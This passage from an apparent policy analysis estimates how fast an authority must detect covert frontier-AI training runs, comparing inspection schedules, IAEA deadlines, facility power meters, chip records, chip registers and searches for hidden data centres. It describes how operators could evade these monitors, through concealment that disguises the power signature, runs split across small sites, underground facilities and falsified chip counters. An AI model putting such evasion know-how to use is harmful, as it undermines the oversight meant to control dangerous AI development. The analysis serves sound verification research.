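| Pretraining, 10^27 FLOP | 58 days | 19 days |

The shortest of these are unrealistic for the reasons given above, especially if the project spreads its chips over several sites. But a run of 10^26 FLOP could take several times as long as the formula gives and still finish within a month.

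According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the plan, the forecasters calculate that a project with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly produce more capable successors. This is much longer than the durations above because it covers a whole research programme, with many experiments and successive models, while the formula covers one run. An authority may therefore have years to find the project if it wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, but it may have only days if it wants to stop every run above 10^26 FLOP.

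A shortage of chips also slows research less than it slows a training run. A run with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long, but AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Lawful developers in the scenario devote about half the world's computing power to AI research, roughly 200 times what the covert project has. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, the project would progress about 60 times more slowly, and work that took lawful developers two months would take it ten years.

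That calculation extrapolates far from a rough estimate. The forecasters disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They attribute most of their uncertainty about the effect of scarce chips to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

A project that lasts a decade would also have to keep its hardware working. A commenter on *AI 2040* believes, without citing a source, that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and asks how the project would replace them. The question also applies to a five-year run on 16 H100s. If the operator cannot replace failed chips, the number of chips in the formula falls during the run, and training takes longer than an estimate based on the initial number.

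Plan A relies on controlling algorithms as well as chips. Its forecasters argue that better algorithms spread to covert projects, while lawful developers' chips do not, so they would restrict work on algorithms and let supervised developers advance mainly by adding chips.

In the discussion of the scenario, an AI Futures Project author considers a covert project with 100,000 chips. The author argues that the project would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, because lawful AI would keep advancing, but might gain a lot during an indefinite halt. By 2040, the project might have cut the computation it needs by a factor of ten or a hundred. If the chips were H100s, the 29-day reference run would then take three days or seven hours by the formula, and a detection deadline based on 29 days would be useless.

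## Setting the deadline for an alarm

If an authority needs 14 days to respond, an alarm must come by day 132 of the 146-day reference run and by day 15 of the 29-day run. The three-day post-training run would end before the authority could respond, even if the alarm came on the first day. Inspectors who visited every site once every 90 days would always arrive in time to stop the 146-day run, but would arrive in time to stop the 29-day run only about one time in six.

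### Subtracting the response time

The table shows the length of each reference run on H100s minus the response time. The last column assumes that inspectors may pause the chips within a day of an alarm and investigate afterwards.

| Run | Days | Deadline with a 14-day response | Deadline with a one-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 20,000 chips | 146 | Day 132 | Day 145 |
| Pretraining, 100,000 chips | 29 | Day 15 | Day 28 |
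| Post-training, 100,000 chips at 5% utilisation | 23 | Day 9 | Day 22 |
| Post-training, 100,000 chips at 10% utilisation | 12 | None | Day 11 |
| Post-training, 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation | 3 | None | Day 2 |

Fourteen days is an assumption, since no institution has yet had to stop a covert training run. The authority might spend one day giving notice, four examining chips and records, seven getting governments to decide, and two shutting the run down.

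A day's notice has a precedent in the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out to check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA announces routine inspections at least 24 hours ahead at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week ahead elsewhere. A week's notice would lengthen the 14-day response to 20 days and move the deadline for the 29-day run from day 15 to day 9.

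The seven days for a decision are harder to defend. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. If each government wants its own experts to review the evidence, a week may be too short. Each day saved on the decision gives monitors another day to notice the run, so faster decisions can help as much as better sensors.

### When no alarm can come in time

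For the three-day run, the parties would have to settle most of the response before any alarm. The treaty could specify which findings justify a temporary pause and who may order it. If the pause took effect within a day, the deadline for an alarm would be day 2. Monitors would have to watch almost continuously to meet it, because randomly timed checks averaging one every 90 days would have only a 2% chance of catching the run by then.

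A government could also abuse a power to pause chips at short notice by raising an alarm in bad faith to halt a rival's lawful work. For this sort of reason, Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. To reduce this risk, the parties could agree in advance on the conditions for a pause, limit its length, and require a new decision to extend it.

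The alternative is to prevent forbidden runs or slow them down. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals for international agreements. Five of the proposals restrict the connections between chips, four require an authority's approval before training, and four include kill-switches. Three would use firmware that lets chips work only with a valid licence. Two limit the chips' speed or the precision of their arithmetic.

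An approval rule saves time even though a violator will not ask for approval. Inspectors who find an unapproved run above the limit don't have to establish what the model is for, because the run is already a violation.

Licences could shorten the response further. The three-day run requires 10^20 operations from each of its 100,000 chips. If a licence covered one day of work at that pace, each chip would need three licences to finish. An authority that became suspicious could then withhold the next licence without sending anyone to the site. This works only if the operator can't collect licences in advance.

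Limiting chip speed gives the authority more time to detect and stop a run. Chips slowed to a fifth of their normal speed would need nearly 15 days for the same run, which leaves half a day to raise an alarm if the response takes 14 days. At a tenth of normal speed, the run would last 29 days and the alarm would have to come by day 15. But lawful work on those chips would slow down just as much. Restricting connections between chips is more selective, because chips that train a model together must exchange results at every step, while separate copies of a finished model can answer users independently. This restriction would probably hinder pretraining more than RL, because chips in RL spend much of their time generating attempts.

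Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort if monitoring still leaves doubt, because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. They assess only whether such measures are technically feasible, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections. A government might well refuse to switch off a data centre that its economy depends on.

None of these measures works on chips outside the monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. To prevent a three-day run on such chips, the authority would have to find the site before training began.

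### How often to look

Suppose that inspectors visit every site once every 90 days, always recognise a run in progress, and start the response immediately. If the operator does not know the schedule, the run is equally likely to start at any point between two visits. The chance of a timely check is then

chance = deadline ÷ interval between checks, up to 100%

With visits 90 days apart, at least one always falls in the 132 days before the 146-day run's deadline. The 29-day run (29.2 days before rounding) reaches its deadline after 15.2 days, so the chance of a visit by then is 15.2 ÷ 90 = 17%.

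Inspectors can also come at random. If a check is equally likely on every day, however recent the last one was, and checks average one every 90 days, the formula becomes

chance = 1 − e^(−deadline ÷ average interval)

146-day run: 1 − e^(−132 ÷ 90) = 77%

29-day run: 1 − e^(−15.2 ÷ 90) = 16%

Random checks do worse here because some of the gaps between them are much longer than 90 days, but an operator can't plan around them. An operator who knows a fixed schedule could start the 29-day run the day after a visit and finish two months before the next one, which would reduce the chance of a timely check from 17% to zero. The 146-day run is too long to fit between visits, so knowing the schedule would not help the operator.

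Nuclear inspectors already use random timing. Baker describes random timing and short notice as ways to stop states from preparing for a visit or removing the evidence. If a treaty promised exactly one visit on a random day in each quarter, an operator whose visit came in the first week would know that the next 12 weeks were free, so the authority has to be able to return the next day. It could also add random checks to a fixed 90-day schedule. This would double the number of visits, but it would make a timely check of the 146-day run certain and keep the 16% chance for the 29-day run.

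A chance of 16% is low by nuclear standards. For checks on nuclear accounts, the IAEA plans for a 90% probability of detection where it wants a high level and 20% where it accepts a low one. To reach 90% with random checks, an authority needs

average interval = deadline ÷ ln 10

That is one check every 57 days for the 146-day run and one every 6.6 days for the 29-day run. Fixed visits every 15 days would also catch the shorter run in time, even if the operator knew the schedule.

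Real checks will miss some runs. If each random check has an independent 50% chance of recognising a run, the effect is the same as halving the number of checks, and the chance of a timely discovery falls to 52% for the 146-day run and 8% for the 29-day run. More visits can make up for independent misses, but not for misses with a lasting cause, such as inspectors not knowing the site exists. Advance notice also weakens checks, because even one day gives the operator time to pause the run.

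### Planning for the shortest plausible run

The two pretraining runs last 88 days on average, and a deadline based on that average would fall on day 74. By then, the operator with 100,000 chips would have had a finished model for 45 days. The average is a poor guide because an operator with spare chips can shorten the run to beat the deadline. A deadline of day 15 leaves time to stop both runs.

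An authority should estimate the shortest plausible run by assuming that a violator has the most chips it could gather, runs them at the highest realistic utilisation, and uses the least computation that would produce the forbidden model. It can ignore cases that need more chips than anyone could divert or hide. If responding would take longer than that run, no improvement in detection will be enough, and the authority will need advance powers or technical limits.

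The stricter deadline would require many more inspections and disrupt lawful sites more. Visits every 15 days come to 24 a year at each site, compared with fewer than three if the authority plans only for the 146-day run. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the most the IAEA usually allows in statistical tests of nuclear accounts, the stricter schedule would produce about 120 false alarms a year across 100 lawful sites, and the looser one about 14. If each alarm paused a site for 14 days, the average site would lose 17 days a year instead of two. With one real violation a year, fewer than 1% of alarms under the stricter schedule would be correct.

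Sensors that watch continuously have the same problem. Kimpson and colleagues test a method that examines a data centre's power use in five-minute windows. A day has 288 of these, so a 1% error rate per window would give nearly three false detections a day at an innocent site. To reduce these, they combine evidence from many windows. One of their rules, which counts detections over a fixed period, raised two false alarms in 2,000 day-long tests without training. But the time spent collecting evidence adds to detection latency, and a full day would be a third of a three-day run.

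More frequent checks are also more intrusive. To check that certain missile plants were not shipping banned missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other station monitors beside its facilities. Baker reports that 30 people lived and worked near a plant, watching its perimeter and inspecting large objects leaving it. Data centre owners may object to such a permanent presence, since inspectors could learn about their models, data and customers.

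An authority could limit these costs by setting a separate deadline for each size of site. A site with 20,000 H100s needs at least about 146 days to finish the 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilisation, so inspectors could visit it far less often than one with 100,000. The IAEA makes a similar distinction. It may inspect facilities with very little nuclear material at most once a year, while those that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium may have inspectors present continuously.

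However, five sites with 20,000 chips each could work on one run and finish it much sooner than any one of them could alone. Nuclear inspectors face a comparable trick, in which a state moves material from one facility to another so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA can respond by inspecting several facilities at once.

### How the nuclear deadlines work

The IAEA also derives its deadlines from how fast a violator could work. It estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimate assumes that the state already has all the necessary facilities, has tested the process and has made the other components. It leaves out transport and final assembly.

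In the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA says that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. It sets these goals for states where it has not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear material and activities:

| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
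| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Assuming that the violator is fully prepared supports planning for the shortest plausible run. The goals are less strict than that assumption. A state that took plutonium metal could have its weapon parts three weeks before the month was up. The goals also cover only the time to detection and allow no time for a response. Applied to the 29-day run, the same rule would allow an alarm as late as about the day the run finished.

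A more basic problem with the comparison is that a covert training run leaves all the chips in place. Stolen plutonium is still missing at the next count, so a monthly inspection can reveal any theft since the last one. But inspectors who arrive a day after a training run ends may find nothing unless the chips keep records, as Shavit proposed. Monthly visits on a schedule unknown to the operator would therefore have only about a 50% chance of catching the 29-day run by its deadline.

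Nuclear conversion times are also stable. The 2022 edition of the glossary gives the same four ranges as the 2001 edition. Training runs can become much shorter within a year, so an AI authority that copied the nuclear approach would have to recalculate its deadlines far more often.

### Whether one run is the right window

The deadlines so far count from the start of the forbidden run, but the operator may need months of preparation first. Suppose a covert operator used the same 100,000 chips for the whole project. If the final run took 22.6% of the computing, the share Denain and Wu estimate for MiniMax, the 29-day run would be the last part of a 129-day project. At OpenAI's share of 9.6%, the project would last about 300 days.

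On the 129-day timetable, random checks averaging one every 90 days would have a 72% chance of finding the project in time, up from 16%. That assumes inspectors can tell that the experiments are leading to a forbidden run, which may be difficult if each experiment is small and lawful. The companies' figures probably overstate the preparation, since they include basic research and models that were never released. The operator could also do the experiments before the agreement takes effect. Preparation therefore does not justify a later deadline, though it gives the authority an extra chance to act.

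Gan uses a rival's catch-up time as the window instead. If the agreed pause does not end first, the leader keeps its lead over a rival that secretly resumes development as long as

detection delay + implementation delay < rival's catch-up time

Here the implementation delay is how long the leader takes to restart its own development. The leader does not have to stop the rival's training run. In Gan's illustrative model, the rival starts six months behind and computing power doubles every six months. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

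A fixed standard can therefore fail during a long pause. Suppose the parties require detection within a year, and the rival breaks the agreement at month 12. Detecting the violation ten months later would meet the standard, but the rival would already have caught up. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time, ending the pause earlier or adding other safeguards.

In Gan's model, stopping a violation takes much more detection than deterring one. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of discovery within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating not worthwhile for the rival, but a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To raise the chance of discovery to 90%, monitors would have to make a finding every 5.2 months on average, or every 2.5 months after two years. That is still much less demanding than the check every 6.6 days needed for the 29-day run.

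The figures depend heavily on who the rivals are. A rival with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Between countries of equal capability, the violator would be ahead immediately and the window would disappear. Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once a rival overtakes it, even though the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first in the simulation.

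An agreement meant both to prevent a dangerous model and to preserve the balance between rivals has to meet the earlier of the two deadlines. For the 29-day run, the deadline based on the run is clearly earlier. For the 146-day run, the two deadlines are closer together, because Gan's window shrinks to about 175 days after two years.

The deadline based on the run's length will also shrink. Suppose better algorithms cut the 146-day run to 49 days after one year and 16 after two. If the response takes 14 days, the deadline would move from day 132 to day 35 and then to day 2. After three years the run would take five days, which is shorter than the response, so no alarm could stop it.

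## Which monitoring methods are fast enough

Simulations suggest that a power meter at a known data centre could detect most pretraining runs within hours, well before the deadlines of day 15 and day 132. The main studies of verification contain no comparable results for finding an undeclared site. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies may be the best hope of finding one, but how long they would take is guesswork. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how soon they could raise an alarm.

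| Method | Where it works | Time to an alarm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter, run not concealed | Known sites | About half an hour | Simulation, plus arithmetic |
| Power meter, strongest concealment tested | Known sites | 44% within an hour, 87% within a day, most of the rest never | Simulation |
| Sensors on or beside each chip | Known sites | Accuracy figures only | Experiments |
| Sampled chip records | Registered chips | Depends on the number of chips inspected | Calculation for a system not yet built |
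| Chip tracking | Registered chips | Depends on the number of checks; could come before training | Calculation |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Perhaps days or weeks | Judgement |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Anywhere | No estimate | Judgement |

### How a power meter recognises training

Chips in a training run draw less power while they exchange results than while they calculate. Thousands of them switch between the two in step, about once a second, so the site's total power use rises and falls with the same rhythm. A data centre that answers users' requests has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish all the time. Kimpson and colleagues propose to look for the rhythm with a meter that the authority owns and installs on the site's power supply, so that the authority doesn't have to trust the operator's chips or staff.

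The rhythm of a real run drifts, for example when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. This defeats simple tests. One that looks for a fixed frequency found 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly and 23% when it drifted more. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that astronomers and sonar operators use to follow a faint signal as its frequency changes. It splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies. Then it looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

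score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of frames

Training produces one strong frequency that changes slowly, so a path that follows it incurs little penalty. Ordinary use produces brief peaks at scattered frequencies, and the penalty for jumping between them cancels the path's gains.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute observations without a large training run would cause a false detection. They then simulated 200 unconcealed runs at each of six levels of drift. The method detected all the runs at low and moderate drift and 96% at the highest level, and its detection rate was never more than four percentage points below the theoretical optimum. A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

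Since one positive observation isn't enough for an alarm, the method turns each observation into a factor and multiplies the factors together:

factor = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

Here p is the share of innocent observations that score at least as high. An observation in the top 1% has a factor of at least 5, while an unremarkable one has a factor below 1 and reduces the product. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. Five positive observations in a row are enough, since 5^5 is 3,125. An unconcealed run would therefore usually raise the alarm in about 25 minutes.

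An authority would have to restart this calculation regularly, because the product shrinks towards zero during weeks of innocent use, and a run that began after that would need a long time to bring it back up. In the simulations, three of 2,000 day-long tests without a large training run ended in a false alarm. At that rate, a fresh test every day at each of 100 lawful sites would produce about 55 false alarms a year, fewer than half as many as the visits every 15 days considered earlier would produce.

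### What it costs to hide from the meter

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight concealment strategies at 46 settings, assuming that the operator knows exactly how the detector works. At 43 of the settings, the meter still caught at least 95% of five-minute observations. The other three all made the rhythm of training irregular. Some did so by adding pauses, which more than doubled the training time and hid at most a quarter of observations.

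A further variant was the strongest. It hid 73% of five-minute observations without slowing the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of work. To reach the same quality, the operator needed 93% more computation. On a fixed number of chips, that lengthens the 29-day run (29.2 days before rounding) to

29.2 × 1.93 = 56 days

With a 14-day response, the deadline for an alarm would move from day 15 to day 42.

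The meter would detect most of these runs well before then. Evidence accumulates as a run continues, and the meter caught 44% of the concealed runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with a planned false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. But for 25 of the 26 runs still undetected after a day, the evidence was not growing on average, so this test would probably never have caught them. The authority would need another method to catch those runs, even with the extra 27 days that concealment gives it.

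An operator who could choose the speed of a run's training steps might escape detection more often than the 13% average, because how well a run can be hidden depends on that speed. An operator with spare chips could also avoid the delay. A concealed run on 193,000 chips instead of 100,000 would still take about 29 days if the larger cluster were equally efficient.

The 93% figure comes from a very small experiment, in which Kimpson and colleagues trained a model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, using a single A100. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be the same for a model thousands of times larger. When they adjusted the training settings to suit the concealment, the penalty fell to 81%, which would make the run 53 days long. For a related strategy, theory predicts a penalty of between 53% and 184%, depending on the critical batch size, which would make the run 45 to 83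 days long. In the experiment, however, the penalty for that strategy was 267%, well above the 163% that theory predicted for the small model.

An authority should therefore keep day 15 as its deadline. The operator might decide not to conceal the run, hoping for a slow response.

### Where the meter could fail

All the detection rates come from simulated power data. The simulated training follows a model that Ko and Zhu built in 2025 from published measurements of chips and data centres, but they could not test it precisely, because companies keep whole-site measurements secret. The simulation of ordinary use has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and have not compared it with measured data. The false-alarm rate depends on how innocent sites use power, so it could be quite different in practice. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test the method on real training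 across many chips.

The meter detects a rhythm, but training isn't the only source of one. A site that processes a large backlog of requests in bulk may repeat the same cycle of calculation and communication. The power controls on an A100 also cause a fluctuation every two or three seconds when its workload varies. An authority could list the rhythms at each site that don't come from training and ignore them, as astronomers do with known interference, but an operator who knew the list could try to make a training run match one of them.

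Monitoring is harder when a site is allowed to train small models or fine-tune existing ones, because the meter will detect those lawful runs too and can't distinguish them from a run that is too large.

The size of the site also matters. The simulated sites always ran a few small background training jobs, each using about 1.25% of the power for AI, which the detector classified as innocent. At a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, like Colossus 2, that share is nearly 19,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the 146-day reference run uses. The method found every main run that took at least a fifth of the power, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test main runs with smaller shares. Very large sites would probably need a separate meter for each hall or row of machines.

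Equipment that smooths a site's power use could also weaken or remove the signal. Operators may have a legitimate reason to install it, since large swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid. The authority could place its meter between that equipment and the chips.

The biggest gap is in post-training, because none of the simulated runs used reinforcement learning (RL). During RL, the model generates attempts at tasks, which resembles answering users. A power meter may therefore be worst at recognising the runs that must be detected soonest.

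### Sensors closer to the chips

Readings from individual chips contain more detail, and Kimpson and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that used them. Rahman and Tajdari took one reading a second from the chips' own counters for power, memory and activity, and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. When they disguised the hardest workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and took ten million readings a second. They separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, and their method worked against many, but not all, attempts at disguise.

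Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways to hide from the probe and found that they reduced training speed by 28–69%. At those speeds, the 29-day run would take between 41 and 94 days on the same chips. Both this study and the simulations suggest that hiding lengthens a run considerably. Gargiulo and Kulp used a real chip, an H200, but they tested only one, so their results don't measure how thousands of chips behave together.

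Like the facility meter, a method that is right 97% of the time still needs repeated readings before anyone can trust an alarm, so these accuracy figures don't directly show how long detection takes.

The operator controls the hardware that contains the counters, so a determined government might falsify their readings. A probe avoids that problem, but a site with 100,000 chips might need 100,000 probes. Baker and colleagues think one sensor per rack of machines could be enough if the authority accepts less precise results. They also suggest devices that record part of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can check whether it fits the work the operator declared. Recording all of that data would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

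### Inspecting a sample of chips

With Shavit's chip records, the authority can choose the detection latency by deciding how many chips to inspect. Each chip would save snapshots of the weights at random times, once every ten days on average, along with a short code calculated from each snapshot. The operator can't later match that code to different weights. When inspectors find a code, the operator has to show them, in a protected form, the training data and settings that produced the weights. One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to prove the violation.

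The number of chips to inspect depends on how likely each is to hold evidence:

chance per chip = share of the operator's chips in the run × (1 − e^(−days of training ÷ 10))

chips to inspect for a 90% chance of success = ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − chance per chip)

Suppose an operator owns a million H100s and uses 100,000 of them for the 29-day run. By the end, about 95% of those chips have saved at least one snapshot, so each inspected chip has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence, and inspectors need to examine 24. The 146-day run uses 20,000 chips, which makes each inspection a fifth as likely to succeed, but it lasts five times as long. Inspectors who examine 24 chips every month therefore have nearly the same chance of detecting that run.

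Detecting a run in time to stop it takes more inspections than proving it happened. To have a 90% chance of finding the 29-day run by day 15, inspectors would have to examine about three chips a day, or 1,100 a year instead of 290. For a three-day run on the same chips, with a deadline of day 2, they would need to examine about 130 a day, because hardly any chip would have saved a snapshot by then. More frequent snapshots would reduce that number, but each one can briefly delay all the other chips in the run.

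Even these numbers hold only if any undeclared training counts as a violation from its first snapshot and inspectors finish their analysis on the same day. In practice, inspectors might have to move the chip to a neutral site, look for signs of tampering and repeat parts of the training to check the operator's account. Shavit considers how to do that check reliably an open research problem.

Small runs are much harder to find through inspections than large ones because they use a smaller share of the chips. By Shavit's figures for an operator with ten million H100s, finding runs of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 6,000 inspections a year, while finding runs the size of GPT-3 takes 2.4 million. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number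 of inspectors needed grows with the world's computing power, and would be about 1,500 at the 200 million H100-equivalents in AI Futures Project's scenario for the start of 2029.

These methods depend on chips that record their activity accurately. Shavit notes that many of the chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a government, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections. Physical inspection helps, since most attacks on the hardware damage the chip in ways an inspector can see.

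### Noticing that chips are missing

An operator can avoid all these methods by training on chips that the authority isn't watching. If those chips come from a registered data centre, the authority can look for missing chips there.

Scher and Thiergart propose a register of every AI chip, with inspectors who check that a random sample of chips is where it should be. Suppose an operator removes 100,000 chips, or 1%, from a registered stock of ten million. Inspectors who check 230 chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If they make that many checks every month, they will probably notice the removal within a month or so. To have the same chance of detecting a removal of 5,000 chips, they would need about 4,600 checks.

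An alarm about missing chips can come before training starts, because the operator still has to transport, install and connect the chips. It also remains relevant after the run ends, because the chips are still missing, as stolen plutonium would be.

Scher and Thiergart consider a chip register feasible within a year if governments cooperate. New chips would be fairly easy to add because fewer than 20 factories make them. But millions of older chips are already in use and nobody has a complete list of them, so the authority's count would leave out any it failed to register.

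Chips could also report their own location, by measuring how long signals take to travel between them and servers around the world. That would replace occasional checks with almost continuous ones. Scher and Thiergart expect sufficiently secure versions to take at least two years to develop. Once in production, these chips would take more than another year to make up most of the world's supply.

### Looking for a hidden data centre

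If the operator's chips were never on a register, the authority has to find the site. Satellites can photograph large construction projects and measure the heat they give off, and grid operators can see where demand for electricity rises. These methods can at most direct inspectors to a suspicious building, because they don't show what the chips are computing.

Larger sites are easier to detect by their power use. Scher and Thiergart think this method may be effective above 50,000 chips, which would draw about 60 megawatts by their figures. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they consider that too little to stand out. Around 500 data centres worldwide already exceeded 10 megawatts in 2023, and most data-centre electricity goes to work other than AI. If chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year, the computing power of 5,000 H100s will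 need only about 2 megawatts after three years.

A site that small, with 5,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation, can complete 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in six days. Twenty such sites together have as many chips as the 29-day run. In an illustration by Scher and Thiergart, splitting a run among 20 sites makes it 30% more expensive. If all the extra expense came from longer training, the run would last 38 days, and no site would use enough power to be detected by it.

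Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for hidden sites only as supplements to stronger methods, because an operator could build underground, underwater or inside an ordinary-looking facility. They see some value in forcing the operator to hide a site in these ways. Few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, for example, and each one the operator hires adds people who might reveal the site.

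None of the studies discussed here reports a test of how long any of this would take. MIRI's researchers expect it to take days or weeks for a large data centre, which would be fast enough for a 146-day run and possibly for a 29-day one. That estimate is a judgement, and it doesn't apply to a run spread over small sites.

### People who know about the run

Secret projects need staff, who could report them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, eight of which are aimed at covert projects. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among those eight, followed by intelligence agencies, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. The paper covers research rather than training runs, but the same people and methods would matter for both.

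A large model involves hundreds of potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Governments could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Scher points to the American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a whistleblower's own government is breaking the agreement, he suggests asylum for them and their family.

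People who know about a covert run might not report it in time. Suppose 287 people know about the 29-day run, each decides independently whether to report it, and the authority believes the first report. For a 90% chance that the authority hears by day 15, each person would need about a 17% chance of reporting in any given year. For the 146-day run, with a deadline of day 132, 2% would be enough. If only 30 people knew about the shorter run, each would need an 84% chance, which is hard to imagine among staff a government had chosen for their loyalty.

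The number of people who know about a covert project may fall, since AI systems already do much of the programming at leading companies. Baker and colleagues still expect a project to need some humans to lead it and look after its buildings.

Intelligence agencies don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, because they can intercept messages, break into computers, recruit informants and follow chip purchases. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Scher expects AI projects to be harder to find than weapons programmes, because only their chips and data centres have a noticeable physical presence, and a research project may need few of them.

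Neither catalogue estimates how soon such methods would produce an alarm. Baker and colleagues assessed their mechanisms for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and how quickly governments could set them up, but not for speed of detection. Scher ranked his by informally comparing their costs and benefits.

A tip about an undeclared site also takes longer to act on than an alarm from a meter. The authority may know that a run exists without knowing where, and it has no standing right to enter the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model because it lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, with no right of refusal. No member has used that power, so there is no record of how quickly a government would admit inspectors. The 14 days assumed for a response could be far too few.

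### Why the slowest method matters most

An operator who knows how the authority monitors each kind of site will choose the kind where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues conclude that a monitoring regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. Better power meters at known sites would therefore do little to stop a violator who already has a hidden site.

Code inspections would still make the violation harder. Scher expects that if most large clusters are supervised, a covert project will have only small ones of its own. It could develop new methods on those, but would want to borrow a large, monitored cluster to train a powerful model with them. Inspectors who review the code for such runs could then look for undeclared methods. This works only as long as hidden clusters are too small to train the powerful model.

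The authority's best chance of finding a large enough hidden site may come before training begins. Suppose intelligence agencies take six months on average to discover such a site, with the same chance of finding it each day. If they started searching when the 29-day run began, they would have only an 8% chance of finding the site by day 15. If they had also searched during the year in which the operator built and equipped it, the chance would be 88%. An operator who finished building before anyone started looking would still face only the 8% chance.
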